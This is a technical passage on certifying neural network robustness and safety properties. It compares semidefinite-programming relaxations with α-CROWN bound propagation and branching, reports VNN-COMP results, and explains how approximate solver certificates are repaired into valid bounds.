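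Tighter bounds on each unit gave a further 27 per cent improvement. Khalife and colleagues compute them by enclosing each hidden layer's outputs in a polytope, with one semidefinite program per direction, and then using linear programs to bound the next layer's inputs. Each direction takes 0.03 seconds in the first layer and 14.2 seconds in the sixth, and different directions can run in parallel. Supplying the resulting bounds to α-CROWN shrank its output intervals by about 33 per cent. The slower method can therefore be run first to provide bounds for a faster one, and those bounds remain valid in every subproblem a verifier later creates by splitting.

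Changing the solver can also avoid the large linear systems. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* presents a method that adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. Memory use grows only linearly with the number of units. The method handled convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 units in at most about three hours per verification problem on a graphics processor.

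For one such network, trained on MNIST, the method verified 87.8 per cent of the test images, compared with 0.4 per cent for linear programming. On a larger CIFAR-10 network it verified 32.8 per cent, while attacks failed on 64 per cent. In preliminary experiments, the gap between these two figures widened as networks grew. The paper's network model alternates affine layers, such as convolution and average pooling, with activations that act on each entry separately, so it excludes max pooling.

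### What bound propagation does instead

α-CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit by a straight line above or below its graph, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only a linear function of the input remains. The maximum of that function over a box is immediate.

For a leaky ReLU whose input can have either sign, the upper line is the chord between the end points, and the lower line can be any line y = ax with a between the leak slope and 1. For max pooling, any weighted average of the entries is a lower bound, and the largest of their upper bounds is an upper bound. A clip is two ReLUs in succession, each with its own lines.

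The two leaky ReLUs that receive the same input x, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and leak slope 0.1, show how this compares with a semidefinite program. The upper line for the first is 0.55x + 0.45 and the lower line for the second is ax, so

y₁ − y₂ ≤ (0.55 − a)x + 0.45.

The bound is 0.9 with a = 0.1 and 0.45 with a = 0.55. Without links, 0.45 is also the best bound the semidefinite program can prove. α-CROWN uses gradient steps to search for such slopes.

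Linking the units and splitting the problem at x = 0 both give the true value, 0. Splitting works because both units are linear on each side and their outputs cancel. A verifier that branches can therefore replace one difficult program with two trivial ones, but the number of cases can grow exponentially in a large network.

This approach does well in competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) covers seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branching. The descriptions of the top six tools mention linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, clause learning and branching, but not semidefinite programming.

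The time limits help explain this. The problems in one benchmark may take at most six hours in total, which allows, for example, 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems. Computing a single ACAS Xu bound with linked blocks took longer than that.

The description of α,β-CROWN lists max and average pooling as supported operations. It does not name leaky ReLU or clipping, but both can be rewritten with ReLUs, which α,β-CROWN supports. The vggnet16 benchmark is based on VGG-16, which uses max pooling. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and nnenum all entered this benchmark, but that does not mean they solved it.

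Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. A separate competition covers neural networks that control physical systems, where clipped commands are common. Four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, worked on its 12 benchmarks that year, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026).

### From a solver's answer to a proof

A solver's answer to the main program is only approximate, like the certificates for fitted constraints, so it is not yet a proof. In the single-ReLU example, suppose we keep the same multipliers but try to prove y ≤ d with d = 1 − 10⁻⁸, which is false because y = 1 when x = 1. A valid certificate requires the matrix's largest eigenvalue to be at most zero. Here it is about 7 · 10⁻⁹, so a solver that tolerates errors of 10⁻⁸ would accept the false certificate.

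Bounds on the signals make it possible to repair such an answer. First set any slightly negative multiplier of an inequality to zero, and let δ be the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. If δ is positive and each of the N entries of z lies between −1 and 1, then zᵀMz ≤ δN for the whole matrix M. The input and activation terms are nonnegative, so the safety term satisfies 2(cᵀf(x) − d) ≤ δN, and hence

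cᵀf(x) ≤ d + δN/2.

In the example, N = 3 and the correction of about 10⁻⁸ brings the bound back to 1. Once the signals are scaled to this range, an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ would raise the bound for the 514-row matrix by less than 0.000003.

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* relies on the same principle, so its method can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. During the search, the method estimates the eigenvalue in 0.2 seconds per step. For the final certificate, it computes a full eigendecomposition, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network. This computation still has rounding error, so a fully rigorous proof also needs a guaranteed bound on that error.

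The constraints can be wrong too, as the misprints in DeepSDP's leaky ReLU matrices show. Khalife and colleagues checked their saturation constraints in Rocq, and checked both the saturation and tanh constraints with Z3 and Alt-Ergo, SMT solvers that decide whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be true. These checks establish that each function satisfies its constraints, but not that the multipliers found later prove the safety property. For the tanh controller, Khalife and colleagues separately confirmed the final bounds with α,β-CROWN.

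The constraints describe exact arithmetic, but a network running on a computer rounds its results. SMT solvers can account for rounding, and Khalife and colleagues leave this extension of their verification to future work. Among the competition tools, PyRAT already computes bounds that allow for floating-point errors. Tools have a strong reason to be careful, since a correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.
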